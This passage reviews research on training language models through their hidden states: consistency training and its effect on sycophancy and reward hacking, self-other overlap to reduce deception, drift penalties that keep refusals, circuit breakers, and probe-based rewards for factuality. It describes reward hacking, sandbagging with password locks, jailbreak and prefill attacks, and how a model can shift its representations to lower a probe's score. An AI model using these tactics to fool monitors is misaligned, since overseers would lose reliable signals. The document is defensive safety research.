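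### When selecting answers amplifies a fault

Africa and Mani also proved a result about methods that sample several answers and keep the highest-scoring one. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ shows the fault. If $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, the selected answer is at least as likely to show the fault as a random one, and sampling more answers never lowers the risk. If $\eta$ never rises with the score, the reverse holds.

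The proof rests on the fact that the best of several scores tends to be higher than a single score. If one score is at most $t$ with probability $F(t)$, the best of $k$ independent scores is at most $t$ with probability $F(t)^k$, which is no larger. The selected answer shows the fault with probability

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(S_{\max})\big]$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the best score. Moving scores upward raises this average if $\eta$ increases.

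Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one, and a fault appears in 60% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer has the fault 50% of the time. If we sample two answers and keep the one with the better score, it has a high score three times in four, so it has the fault 55% of the time. With four answers, the figure is almost 59%. If the fault were equally common at both scores, selecting by score would not change how often it appears.

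The measured curves were mostly close to flat. In one test of reward hacking, the fault rate varied only between 47% and 56% across the range of scores, so selection could not have changed it much. Selecting from more answers did not strengthen the effect. With one method, training on a single unselected answer per prompt reduced reward hacking by 22%, while choosing among 2 to 16 answers reduced it by 12% at most.

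Africa and Mani therefore attribute most of the effects to a change in the distribution of answers. Training on answers sampled from the model's normal distribution would have no average effect, just as training against an identical copy has none. Training on greedy answers can change the model's behavior because it favors the most probable answer. Suppose a model solves a coding task honestly 40% of the time and uses each of three different hacks 20% of the time. Its most probable answer is the honest one, so training on that answer alone removes the hacks. But if a model agrees with mistaken users 70% of the time, always in much the same words, the same training makes it agree every time.

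This fits their view that reward hacking is varied and brittle, whereas sycophancy is a single stable habit. They found that the answers of an 8B and a 70B model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This support is only indirect, because they compared two models instead of testing how stable the habit is within one.

The control supports this account for reward hacking, which fell by an average of 7.1 points with greedy answers alone, but not for sycophancy, which barely changed when it should have risen. Africa and Mani conclude that selecting and revising answers contributes to the rise in sycophancy, but the evidence is at most suggestive. Only one of the five methods raised sycophancy significantly more than the control, and most of them also sampled their answers more randomly. The score curves for sycophancy were also roughly flat, so the proposition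 does not explain the rise.

Sycophancy still rose when a separate reward model chose the answers, though by just 1.5 points on average. It fell in only 2 of 20 runs.

### Why the two papers reached different results on sycophancy

Activation consistency moves a model's behaviour on wrapped prompts toward its behaviour on clean ones. If a fault appears in 60% of answers to wrapped prompts, training should reduce it when the rate on clean prompts is 5% and increase it when that rate is 90%. Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts that the model already handled safely in clean form. Africa and Mani started with models that were already faulty, and they attribute the rise in sycophancy to the fault often appearing in these models' answers to clean prompts too.

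That explanation is plausible in general but doesn't fit the paper's own example well. The clean prompt for sycophancy asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, so it contains no user's answer to agree with. The loss of ability is another possible cause, because a model that can no longer work out a divisor can't correct a user who gets it wrong. Repeating the experiment with training that preserves MMLU accuracy would help separate the two explanations.

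Starting from an instruction-tuned model may also reduce the risk. For the five methods that train on generated answers, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Africa and Mani do not give this comparison for activation or output consistency, so it isn't clear that the same holds for those methods.

Induced faults may also behave differently from natural ones. The sycophantic models learned their habit from about 20 examples of arithmetic, whereas an ordinary assistant may acquire sycophancy from many kinds of feedback over a long training period. The results also changed with model size. The five answer-based methods mostly reduced reward hacking in smaller models, but in the 70B models they increased it in all 10 runs, by an average of 23 points. This result is preliminary because each setting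 used only one random seed, but it is a good reason not to assume that a fault will respond the same way in a larger model.

### Matching how a model represents itself and others

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, also train activations to agree across prompts, but their prompts differ in whom they are about. Research on empathy inspired the method. Some studies have found that the brains of unusually altruistic people respond more similarly to their own distress and to other people's.

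One prompt tells the model that it plans to steal an object and asks which room it would suggest to itself. The other replaces the model with a burglar called Bob. The loss is the mean squared difference between the two sets of activations, taken from the output of the attention block at one chosen layer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SOO}} = \mathrm{MSE}\big(A_{\mathrm{self}},\, A_{\mathrm{other}}\big)$$

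For language models, the loss has no term to preserve other abilities.

In the main test, the model plays a character who knows which of two rooms holds a valuable object and wants to steal it. Bob, who also wants the object, asks where it is. An answer counts as deceptive if it points him to the other room. Carauleanu and colleagues also used two new scenarios, a treasure hunt and an escape room. The table shows the share of deceptive answers before and after training.

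| Model | Burglar | Treasure hunt | Escape room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% → 17.3% | 100% → 99.7% | 98.8% → 59.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% → 9.4% | 100% → 0% | 98.8% → 6.6% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% → 2.7% | 99.6% → 0% | 100% → 0.5% |

Asking the models to be honest made almost no difference. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, stayed level for Mistral and fell by 0.4 to 0.5 points out of 10 for the two larger models. The models could still distinguish themselves from Bob. When a model and Bob had seen an object in different places, Mistral and Gemma always answered correctly where Bob would think it was, and CalmeRys did so 95% of the time.

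The method greatly reduced deception, and in the bigger models the reduction carried over to new scenarios. But all three scenarios involve telling a rival where something is, so the models may have learned little more than to give Bob the directions they would give themselves. Carauleanu and colleagues compared their method only with asking the models to be honest. Fine-tuning the same models on honest answers would show whether matching activations adds anything.

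Activation distance did not reliably track behaviour here either. In Gemma, training reduced deception by about 90 points, but the distance between the two prompts, averaged over the MLP layers, which process each position separately, was 0.527 both before and after. Carauleanu and colleagues then measured the attention layers, where the distance had fallen from 11 to 7.7. The choice of layers can therefore affect whether the distance appears to track behaviour.

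The distance was more informative in a small reinforcement learning experiment. One agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal, and a second agent tended to follow it. Carauleanu and colleagues trained one version of the first agent to lure the follower to the wrong landmark and another to go straight to the goal. They measured the distance between the first agent's activations with and without the follower in view. Averaged over 500 or more episodes, this distance identified the deceptive version every time. The networks had only two layers of 64 units, and the experiment compared two known policies, which is much easier than detecting deception in a language model.

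Africa and Mani cite self-other overlap as related work but do not include it among their seven methods. Carauleanu and colleagues propose testing it on *sleeper agents*, models trained to hide a harmful behaviour until a trigger appears. This would show whether the method still works when a model has been trained to deceive, instead of deceiving in response to a story in the prompt.

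## Penalties that keep representations close to a reference model

Unlike activation consistency training, a *drift penalty* compares the model being trained with a frozen reference model on the same input. The reference is usually the same model before training.

Developers use drift penalties because further training can undo safety training, even when the new data are harmless. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on reasoning problems and everyday dialogue. The model's reasoning accuracy rose from 41.6% to 66.0%, but the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse, many of them inside jailbreak prompts, rose from 6.1% to 61.2%. If refusals depend on how the model represents a harmful request, keeping those representations from changing should preserve the refusals. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) uses the same kind of penalty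 to keep a reward model's general features intact while it learns preferences from a single domain.

### The penalty and its variants

The penalty is added to the ordinary task loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{l \in M} \big\| P_l\big(h_{\theta,l}(x) - h_{\theta_0,l}(x)\big) \big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $h_{\theta,l}(x)$ is the hidden state at layer $l$ for input $x$, $\theta_0$ is the reference model's weights, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. $M$ is the set of layers the penalty covers, and the matrix $P_l$ selects the directions it penalizes. The penalty has no effect until the task loss has moved the hidden states.

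The simplest version penalizes changes from the reference model in every direction of the representation space. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) applies one such penalty, LDIFS, at every fifth layer.

Other versions penalize only movement along a single vector. Du and colleagues use the *refusal direction*, which is the average hidden state on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) pair each of 520 harmful requests with a refusal and with a compliant reply, then subtract the average hidden state after compliance from the average after refusal. Because both averages use the same requests, this second vector should reflect the decision to refuse more than the recognition of harm.

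*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state as a few active features from a large set. The method penalises changes in the features tied to refusal and also restricts how the weights can change. *Safety Anchor* penalises changes to the hidden state in any direction, but only at the last layer and only for a few harmful requests.

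| Method | Directions | Layers | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDIFS | All | Every fifth | Training data |
| Du and colleagues | Refusal direction | All | Training data |
| Zhu and colleagues | Safety direction | 5 or 14 chosen layers | Training data |
| Peng and colleagues | Refusal-related features | Several | Harmful prompts |
| *Safety Anchor* | All | Last | Harmful prompts |

A penalty computed on training data does not directly constrain the model's response to harmful requests. Zhu and colleagues argue that its protection extends to those requests because the same weight changes apply to every input. But the effect of a weight change depends on the input, so only experiments can show whether the protection extends that far.

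### How a small drift can remove a safeguard

As with activation consistency training, a model's behaviour can change even when the measured distance is small. Suppose a model's hidden state on a harmful request starts at (10, 1), and the model refuses whenever the second number is positive. Learning a new writing style moves the state to (16, 1), a squared distance of 36, while losing the refusal moves it only to (10, −1), a squared distance of 4.

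Now suppose the training data push toward both changes at once, with a task loss of $(a - 16)^2 + (b + 1)^2$ for a state $(a, b)$:

| Penalty | Final state | Squared drift | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (16, −1) | 40 | No |
| All directions, $\lambda = 0.5$ | (14, −0.33) | 17.8 | No |
| All directions, $\lambda = 1.5$ | (12.4, 0.2) | 6.4 | Yes |
| Second direction only, $\lambda = 1.5$ | (16, 0.2) | 36.6 | Yes |

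The weaker penalty more than halves the drift but doesn't preserve the refusal. The stronger one preserves it, but the model makes only 40% of the useful change in style. Penalising only the second direction preserves the refusal without reducing the useful change in style, although total drift remains almost as large as with no penalty.

As with other underweighted errors, the developer needs outside information about which direction matters. If refusal also depended on a third number, a penalty on the second alone would not protect refusal.

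### Holding one direction in place

Du and colleagues found that the refusal direction shifted during fine-tuning, mostly in the first pass through the data. They therefore compared a weak penalty applied throughout training with a strong one removed after the early stage. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model failed to refuse.

| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
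|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 5.7 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2 | 71.3 | 69.1 |
| Weak penalty throughout | 28.8 | 62.7 | 36.3 |
| Strong early penalty | 20.5 | 37.9 | 33.5 |
| Strong early penalty and 1,000 safety examples | 12.9 | 9.2 | 17.6 |

Reasoning accuracy stayed within about one point of ordinary fine-tuning in every case. A strong penalty throughout training made the models even safer, but they learned less. The safety examples account for part of the result in the last row. On their own, they lowered the rate for Llama-2 to 35.3%, so the penalty and the examples worked better together than either did alone.

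Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 worked solutions in mathematics, code and general reasoning. They measured how often the models answered harmful prompts and how accurately they answered GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Training | 3B, harmful answers | 3B, GPQA | 7B, harmful answers | 7B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 29.7% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
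| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.3% | 28.6% | 25.3% | 35.7% |
| With the safety-direction penalty | 10.0% | 25.9% | 11.3% | 31.3% |

The penalty restored the original level of safety in both models but somewhat reduced science performance. A single direction may be enough because ordinary fine-tuning disrupted the decision to refuse but left the recognition of harm intact. After ordinary fine-tuning, a probe could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones 98% of the time, but probes for whether the model would refuse did no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

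Zhu and colleagues first penalised layers 20 to 26 of the 3B model. This reduced movement in those layers almost to zero, but the model still answered 18.7% of harmful prompts. In the later layers, its states had moved about as far along the safety direction as they had without a penalty. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 produced the result in the table. But penalising more layers did not help in the 7B model, where adding four later layers to the original five raised the rate of harmful answers from 11.3% to 19.3%.

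The 7B model learned from the fine-tuning data to reason at length, and some of its recovery came from doing this less often. After ordinary fine-tuning, it reasoned at length in 60% of its replies to harmful prompts, and 39% of those long replies were harmful. With the penalty, these figures were 18% and 42%. The 3B model's improvement was more useful because it reasoned at length in every reply and the harmful share fell from 42% to 10%.

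The evidence for this method comes from only these two models. Zhu and colleagues did not find the same loss of safety alongside intact reasoning in Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B, so they had nothing to repair in those models. They also didn't compare their penalty with other defences.

### Constraining the weights as well

Peng and colleagues argue that developers should constrain both activations and weights. Consider a layer that computes $y = f(Wh)$. For small changes,

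$$\Delta y \approx f'(W_0 h_0) \odot \big(W_0\, \Delta h + \Delta W\, h_0\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The output can change because the incoming hidden state changed or because the weights did. An activation penalty keeps $\Delta h$ small on the prompts it covers, but the change in weights may still have a large effect on other prompts.

One method constrains the weights by first collecting a layer's inputs on harmful prompts that the original model refuses, in a matrix $X$. It then restricts every weight update to directions in which these inputs hardly vary, so that $\Delta W X \approx 0$. The layer can still learn from other inputs, but its outputs on the harmful prompts stay nearly the same.

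Averaged over three fine-tuning tasks, the percentage of replies to unseen harmful prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe fell sharply, while task accuracy barely changed:

| Model | Unsafe, ordinary fine-tuning | Unsafe, both constraints | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, both constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5 | 10.8 | 85.0 | 85.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0 | 9.8 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
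| Mistral-7B | 64.5 | 24.2 | 85.8 | 85.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2 | 10.1 | 90.7 | 91.6 |

Each constraint also worked fairly well alone. The weight constraint beat most of the other defences tested, and the activation penalty beat two strong ones, but the combination was best on all four models. This supports using both, though the claim that one alone is insufficient seems somewhat too strong.

The protection weakened under harsher fine-tuning conditions. When half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, 30.8% of Llama-2's replies were unsafe, compared with 82.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. In a test of different learning rates, the unsafe share reached 68% at $10^{-4}$. Peng and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, mostly with explicit harmful requests.

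### Total drift is a poor measure of safety

*Safety Anchor* found that a model learning a harmless task can drift further than one that has lost its safeguards, so total drift is not a reliable measure of safety.

A comparison by Kaczér and colleagues gives another reason to doubt penalties on total drift. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of bad answers, each from a narrow domain, and measured emergent misalignment by how often the model then gave harmful replies to unrelated questions.

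| Training data | No penalty | LDIFS | KL penalty on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3% | 26.8% | 2.2% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% | 20.2% | 1.6% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% | 24.4% | 2.0% |

LDIFS barely reduced emergent misalignment, while a KL penalty toward the same reference model nearly eliminated it. Each of these results comes from one run. LDIFS also barely slowed learning on other tasks, so the strength Kaczér and colleagues chose may have been too weak to constrain the model much. They preferred to mix in 5% ordinary instruction data, selecting examples whose answers were assigned much lower probability by misaligned models than by the aligned model. This reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 94% without any penalty.

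Output drift is also an imperfect measure. In one comparison in *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), the method that most improved performance on the reference tasks did not have the lowest KL divergence from the starting model. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies an output penalty only to safety-related tokens, because constraining the whole model often makes it less useful.

*Safety Anchor* proposes a narrower penalty on hidden states. Before fine-tuning, developers record the last layer's hidden state at the end of each of eight harmful requests. During fine-tuning, the penalty keeps those states close to their recorded values. Only the output head comes after this layer, so no later layer can undo the constraint.

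When harmful examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data, an average of 5.7% of replies over four tasks were harmful, compared with 70.7% without the defence. Task performance was about 78% with or without the defence. Using one harmful request worked almost as well as using eight, probably because the model represents such requests similarly. The mean squared distance from the recorded state was about 2.5 for unseen harmful requests and 6.8 for harmless ones.

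The results depended heavily on the choice of layer. On a sentiment task with Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmful replies was 76.8% when the penalty applied to layer 2, 55.9% at layer 30 and 5.8% at layer 32, the last. This resembles the movement Zhu and colleagues found in layers beyond those they penalised. Their penalty still worked on middle layers in the 7B model, perhaps because their training data contained no harmful examples, so the task loss put little pressure on later layers to restore harmful behaviour.

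The anchored state determines only the first token of the reply. That was usually enough to pass these tests, which scored whole replies, but it leaves the model open to the kind of prefill attack that defeated activation consistency training. *Safety Anchor* acknowledges that its penalty does not directly defend against jailbreaks used after training.

### Pushing harmful representations away

*Representation rerouting* reverses the aim of a drift penalty. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models to move their hidden states on harmful text away from where they had been:

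$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\, \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\cos\big(h_{\theta_0}(x_s),\, h_\theta(x_s)\big)\Big) + c_r\, \big\| h_{\theta_0}(x_r) - h_\theta(x_r) \big\|$$

$x_s$ is harmful text, and $x_r$ is text on which the model should behave as before, such as ordinary conversations and refusals. The second term therefore penalizes drift. During training, $c_s$ falls to half its initial value while $c_r$ rises from zero to the same level.

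The cosine is 1 when the old and new states point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The ReLU function turns negative values into zero, so moving the new state past perpendicular does not lower the loss further. If the original state is (3, 0), the loss is 0.71 for (3, 3) and zero for both (0, 3) and (0, −3). The loss does not specify which perpendicular state the model should adopt, and the model's reply may be a refusal or incoherent text.

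Rerouting lowered the average rate of compliance with harmful requests across ten tests, nine of them attacks, from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B. MT-Bench scores fell by less than 0.1 points out of 10. Rerouting also worked against prefill attacks, lowering Llama-3's compliance rate from 84.9% to 3.3%, probably because it changes the hidden states of the harmful reply itself. Stronger attacks tailored to individual inputs have since broken circuit breakers, as Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) note in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*.

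Le and colleagues also tested whether rerouting erases an ability. They trained models to answer science questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password, then added rerouting for prompts without it. Even fine-tuning restored at most 19% of the accuracy lost on prompts without the password, but accuracy with the password was within 0.04 of the original ceiling, so rerouting had suppressed the ability without erasing it. Removing the rerouting adapter also restored the ordinary password lock, as expected, since the adapter was a separate set of weights. The experiment doesn't show what happens to an ability that developers reroute in every context.

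### Inheriting the reference model's faults

A drift penalty preserves the reference model's faults just as it preserves its refusals. Suppose a hidden feature has the value 1 in a biased reference model, and corrective data favour 0. With a task loss of $f^2$ and a penalty of $\lambda(f - 1)^2$, the feature settles at $\lambda/(1 + \lambda)$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ leaves half of the bias, and $\lambda = 4$ leaves 80%. The penalty therefore makes the bias harder to remove but does not increase it. *Safety Anchor* acknowledges the related limit that its method can preserve a model's existing safety but not create it.

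The experimental evidence that a model inherits errors from its reference model comes from penalties on outputs. Kaczér and colleagues trained models on algebra problems in which the operators had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on three versions of the task, but with the KL penalty the model scored at most 1%, no better than before training. If the old meanings had been errors, the penalty would have preserved them. But the effect depends on the task. On questions in Faroese, which the model also could not answer before training, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. LDIFS hardly affected either task.

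*BA-DPO* (2026) describes a method for training a model on human preferences while separating out a bias that the annotators share. In theory, the method should return the model to the reference model's rate of a behaviour, whether or not that rate is neutral. In a test on an actual bias, the reference model signed texts with a woman's name 46.5% of the time, and the trained model did so 49% of the time. *BA-DPO* presents this as the reference model's tilt persisting, but the support is weak because 49% is closer to an even split than to 46.5%.

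*Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026) found a clearer effect in small games. In Kuhn poker, a simple game with a range of equilibrium strategies, a model that played against itself ended near its reference's strategy. References at 0.03 and 0.30 on the scale that distinguishes these strategies led to final values of 0.07 and 0.32, even when the reference was frequently reset toward the current strategy. Nothing in the game favours one equilibrium over another, so the reference could determine which one the model reached. The result doesn't show that a reference can preserve a fault when the training data would correct it.

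The claim that a model trained with a penalty on hidden states inherits the reference model's biases is still supported only by argument. None of these experiments started from a reference model with a known bias and measured how much corrective training it took to remove the bias with and without the penalty. The result would probably depend on which directions the penalty covers. A penalty on the refusal direction alone should do little to prevent a gender bias from changing, but it could make a habit of refusing harmless requests harder to correct.

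## Rewards read from a model's hidden states

A drift penalty can keep a model's hidden states close to where they were, but it can't identify which states accompany a true claim or an honest program. Developers can train a probe to do this using outside labels, then use its output as a reward. Prasad and colleagues used such probes to cut the false claims in a model's answers by 58%. However, more than half of that reduction was available without reinforcement learning, and the probes missed about four in ten false claims. The outcome also depends on how the probe's score is used to update the weights, because some methods let a model lower the score without behaving better.

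### From outside labels to a reward

The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemma-3-12B-IT, the model that Prasad and colleagues wanted to improve, first wrote four answers to each of about 21,000 questions on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Gemini picked out almost 5 million checkable claims from the answers and looked each up on the web twice. It labelled 65% as supported, 23% as unsupported and 12% as undecided, including every claim on which its two checks disagreed. Gemma then tried to correct or withdraw the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the attempts.

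These labels trained four probes on the original Gemma's hidden states. One finds the tokens that make up a claim, and another estimates how likely the claim is to be false. A third grades corrections, and a fourth grades retractions, in which the model withdraws a claim without replacing it. A step of reinforcement learning then works like this:

1. The student, which starts as a copy of Gemma, answers a question.
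2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the answer, and the probes flag claims that have at least a 70% chance of being false.
3. For each of a sample of flagged claims, 32 replies either maintain, correct or retract the claim.
4. The frozen copy processes each reply, and the correction or retraction probe turns its hidden states into a reward between 0 and 1.
5. A policy gradient updates the student, with the 32 replies to each claim as one group.

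The frozen Gemma also judges the replies in words. A vague reply earns nothing, and an illegible one earns −0.2. A retraction earns at most 0.65, because otherwise the student could learn to withdraw every uncertain claim instead of correcting the ones it could.

A model can learn from its own hidden states because they can hold information that it does not use when it writes. Before any reinforcement learning, a single reply from Gemma resolved 17% of the false claims that the probes had correctly flagged. Using the probes to choose among 256 replies raised this to 34%, while using Gemma's own ratings of the same replies, on a scale of 1 to 10, raised it to only 22%.

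In an earlier version of the project, Prasad and colleagues trained a student on Gemma's own ratings, and the student made more false claims than before. They did not repeat that run with their final method, so the result is weak evidence, but we would expect it if a model's poor judgement of its own work became its training signal. The probes also use Gemma's features, but outside labels determine what counts as a good score.

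### Where the 58% comes from

The probes keep running while the finished system writes an answer. If they flag a claim, the student inserts a correction or retraction into the answer and continues from there. The total reduction therefore comes from both the change in the model and these insertions. The table shows the average number of false claims per answer, using Prasad and colleagues' results for three random seeds.

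| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original number |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained student, no insertions | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained student, with insertions | 9.6 | 35% |
| After subtracting the claims that insertions resolve | 7.4 | 12.5% |

Only the 10% change reflects what the student writes by itself. The student made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original model (63.4 versus 63.6), so the change did not come from saying less. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks moved by a point or less, while the score on the tenth, MMLU, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

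The 35% is an in-context effect, meaning that the text after a correction has fewer false claims. The model can no longer build later claims on the error, and Prasad and colleagues suggest that the corrections may also make it more careful in general. The last 12.5% is a net figure, because insertions resolved 3.1 false claims per answer but also wrongly changed 0.9 true ones.

The most useful comparison is with the original Gemma, which made about 31% fewer false claims with the same probes and insertions but no reinforcement learning, mostly through the in-context effect. With a single reply per insertion, as in the original model's test, the trained student made about 57% fewer, so reinforcement learning added roughly 26 percentage points. The reduction was 58% when the probes chose the best of 32 replies for each insertion. Ordinary fine-tuning on the graded corrections and retractions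 gave a 39% reduction in a single run, but did not reduce the model's unaided false claims.

### The false claims that the probes miss

With insertions, the probes caught 56% of the student's false claims, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false. Without insertions, the figures were 61% and 88%. The probes therefore still missed about 4.2 false claims per answer in the finished system.

The probes can miss a false claim because they do not recognise it as a claim or because they give it less than a 70% chance of being false. The second group probably includes falsehoods that Gemma has learned as facts. If the model represents a false date just as it represents a true one, a probe on its hidden states cannot tell them apart. The overall error rates don't show how common such cases are, but sorting the missed claims by subject and by how confidently the model repeats them when asked again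 would help to find out.

Training had less effect on the false claims that the probes missed, but it does not appear to have entrenched them. Without insertions, the number of false claims that the probes could catch fell from 10.9 to 9.6 per answer (12%), while the number they missed fell from 6.6 to 6.2 (7%).

The probes can also learn Gemini's mistakes, such as marking a certain kind of false claim as supported. Gemini also graded the final results, so such mistakes would not show up in the reward or the reported score. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand with their own web searches, which makes widespread mistakes less likely but could easily miss rare ones.

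The trained student also almost never kept a true claim that the probes had wrongly flagged, whereas the original Gemma did so in 29% to 44% of cases. The student learned to change whatever the probes flagged because the training gave no reward for maintaining a claim, even a true one, and the correction and retraction probes had been trained only on replies to false claims.

In one answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the student correctly retracted its invented claim about a raid on a logging operation. It later wrote that it had never heard of the case, then kept alternating between describing the case and retracting what it had written. About 3% of answers went wrong this way. Rewarding the student for keeping true claims is an obvious fix to try.

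### Latent thinking and flow rewards

A score read from hidden states can also improve answers without any change to the weights. Huginn-3.5B is a language model that works through a problem in 32 steps of hidden states before it writes an answer. Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, trained a classifier to predict from those steps whether the answer would be right. The model tries each problem several times, and the method accepts an attempt with score $r_i$ with probability

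$$\exp\!\big((r_i - r_{\max})/\beta\big)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the best score among the attempts. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the best attempt scores 0.9, the method always accepts that attempt when it draws it, but accepts one that scores 0.7 only 14% of the time.

Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 32.6% to 38.5%, compared with 33.3% for a majority vote among attempts. Accuracy in programming rose only from 27.8% to 29.9%. The method also worked with ordinary models if the classifier used hidden states from successive layers. Llama-2-13B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 30.6% to 53.4%, compared with 41.7% for a majority vote.

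This procedure doesn't change the weights, so it can't make a fault harder to train away. It can still select for the classifier's mistakes, which is why Du and colleagues warn against always taking the top score. A larger $\beta$ keeps the choice closer to the model's ordinary behaviour.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RLFR*, reward hidden states that resemble those of good solutions. (Prasad and colleagues use the same abbreviation for their own, different method.) Zhang's group trains a small network $v$ on mixtures of a hidden state $a$ and random noise $\epsilon$. The network has to predict the difference between the two, and its error is

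$$\big\| v\big((1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,a,\; t\big) - (a - \epsilon) \big\|^2$$

where $t$ sets the proportions of the mixture. The error tends to be small for states like those the network has trained on and larger for unfamiliar ones. During reinforcement learning on mathematics, tokens with unusually large errors lower the reward, in addition to the usual check of the final answer. Zhang and colleagues report consistent gains over answer checking alone for Qwen and Llama models.

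The network first learns from a curated set of 93,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions and then, as training proceeds, from the student's own correct answers. That could favour the student's existing methods, because a correct but unusual solution would pass the answer check but lose reward for looking unfamiliar. The curated solutions work against this bias. Counting the distinct methods a student uses before and after training could show whether it occurs.

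### Gradients, live rewards and frozen copies

Suppose a probe gives text $y$ a score $s$ that rises with the chance that the text is harmful. Developers can use this score in three ways, which differ in what a model can change to lower it. As before, $\theta$ is the model in training and $\theta_0$ is its frozen copy.

| Route | Score | What can lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient through live features | $s(h_\theta(y))$ | A different text, or a different representation of the same text |
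| Reward from live features | $s(h_\theta(y))$, treated as a constant | A different text, or a representation that shifts as the weights change |
| Reward from a frozen copy | $s(h_{\theta_0}(y))$ | Only a different text |

If a probe gives harmful replies a score of 2 and harmless ones −2, and the loss for a score $s$ is $\max(0, 1 + s)$, the harmful replies have a loss of 3. The model can lower every score by 3, to −1 and −5, by adding one constant vector to all its hidden states. The loss is then zero for both kinds of reply. Later layers can learn to cancel the added vector, so that the model writes exactly what it wrote before.

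When the gradient passes through live features, shifting those features along the probe's direction is one of the easiest ways to reduce the loss, because the gradient points in that direction. If live features are used only to compute a reward, no gradient passes through the probe, but a given text's score can still change as the weights do, and training reinforces whichever texts score well at the time. A frozen copy always gives the same text the same score, so the student can raise its score only by writing different text.

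The Gemma student's representations barely shifted relative to the probes. When Prasad and colleagues chose among replies using the trained student's hidden states instead of the frozen copy's, the replies still resolved about 55% of correctly flagged claims.

All of these routes deliver the same score, so none of them removes the probe's blind spots. The effect on training also depends on which false claims the probe misses. A probe that misses a random 10% of false claims still penalises every kind of false claim most of the time, but if the missed 10% is exactly the false dates, the model can make up dates without penalty.

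### Frozen probes against refitted ones

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained Gemma-3-1B using probes in two ways, as a reward-like signal and as a source of gradients. In the first method, the original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, and the researchers used a probe to pick the least and most toxic reply to each. They then trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. Since the probe scored every reply before training began, the model could not change the scores by changing its representations. In the second method, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments with a loss that included a probe's score, computed from the model's features as they changed during training.

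The last column of the table shows how well new probes could detect toxicity after training. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random toxic example above a random non-toxic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | – |
| Preferences chosen by a text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| Preferences chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.926 |
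| Preferences chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments | 38% | 0.958 |
| The same, with a penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.973 |

The preference method clearly reduced toxicity, while the gradient penalty removed little of the increase that fine-tuning caused. The two results aren't directly comparable, because only the gradient penalty had to counteract toxic training data. The text classifier also had an advantage, because it both chose the preferences and graded the results. Each result comes from one run and 100 test prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three replies.

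With the gradient penalty, the AUC of the probe used in training fell only slightly, from 0.974 to 0.942. Wehner and Fritz think training lowered the scores of toxic and non-toxic text together, leaving their order mostly intact, as with the constant shift in the example above. A possible remedy is to refit the probe. In the example, refitting moves the threshold from 0 to −3, so the harmful replies again score 2 and training can again lower their scores.

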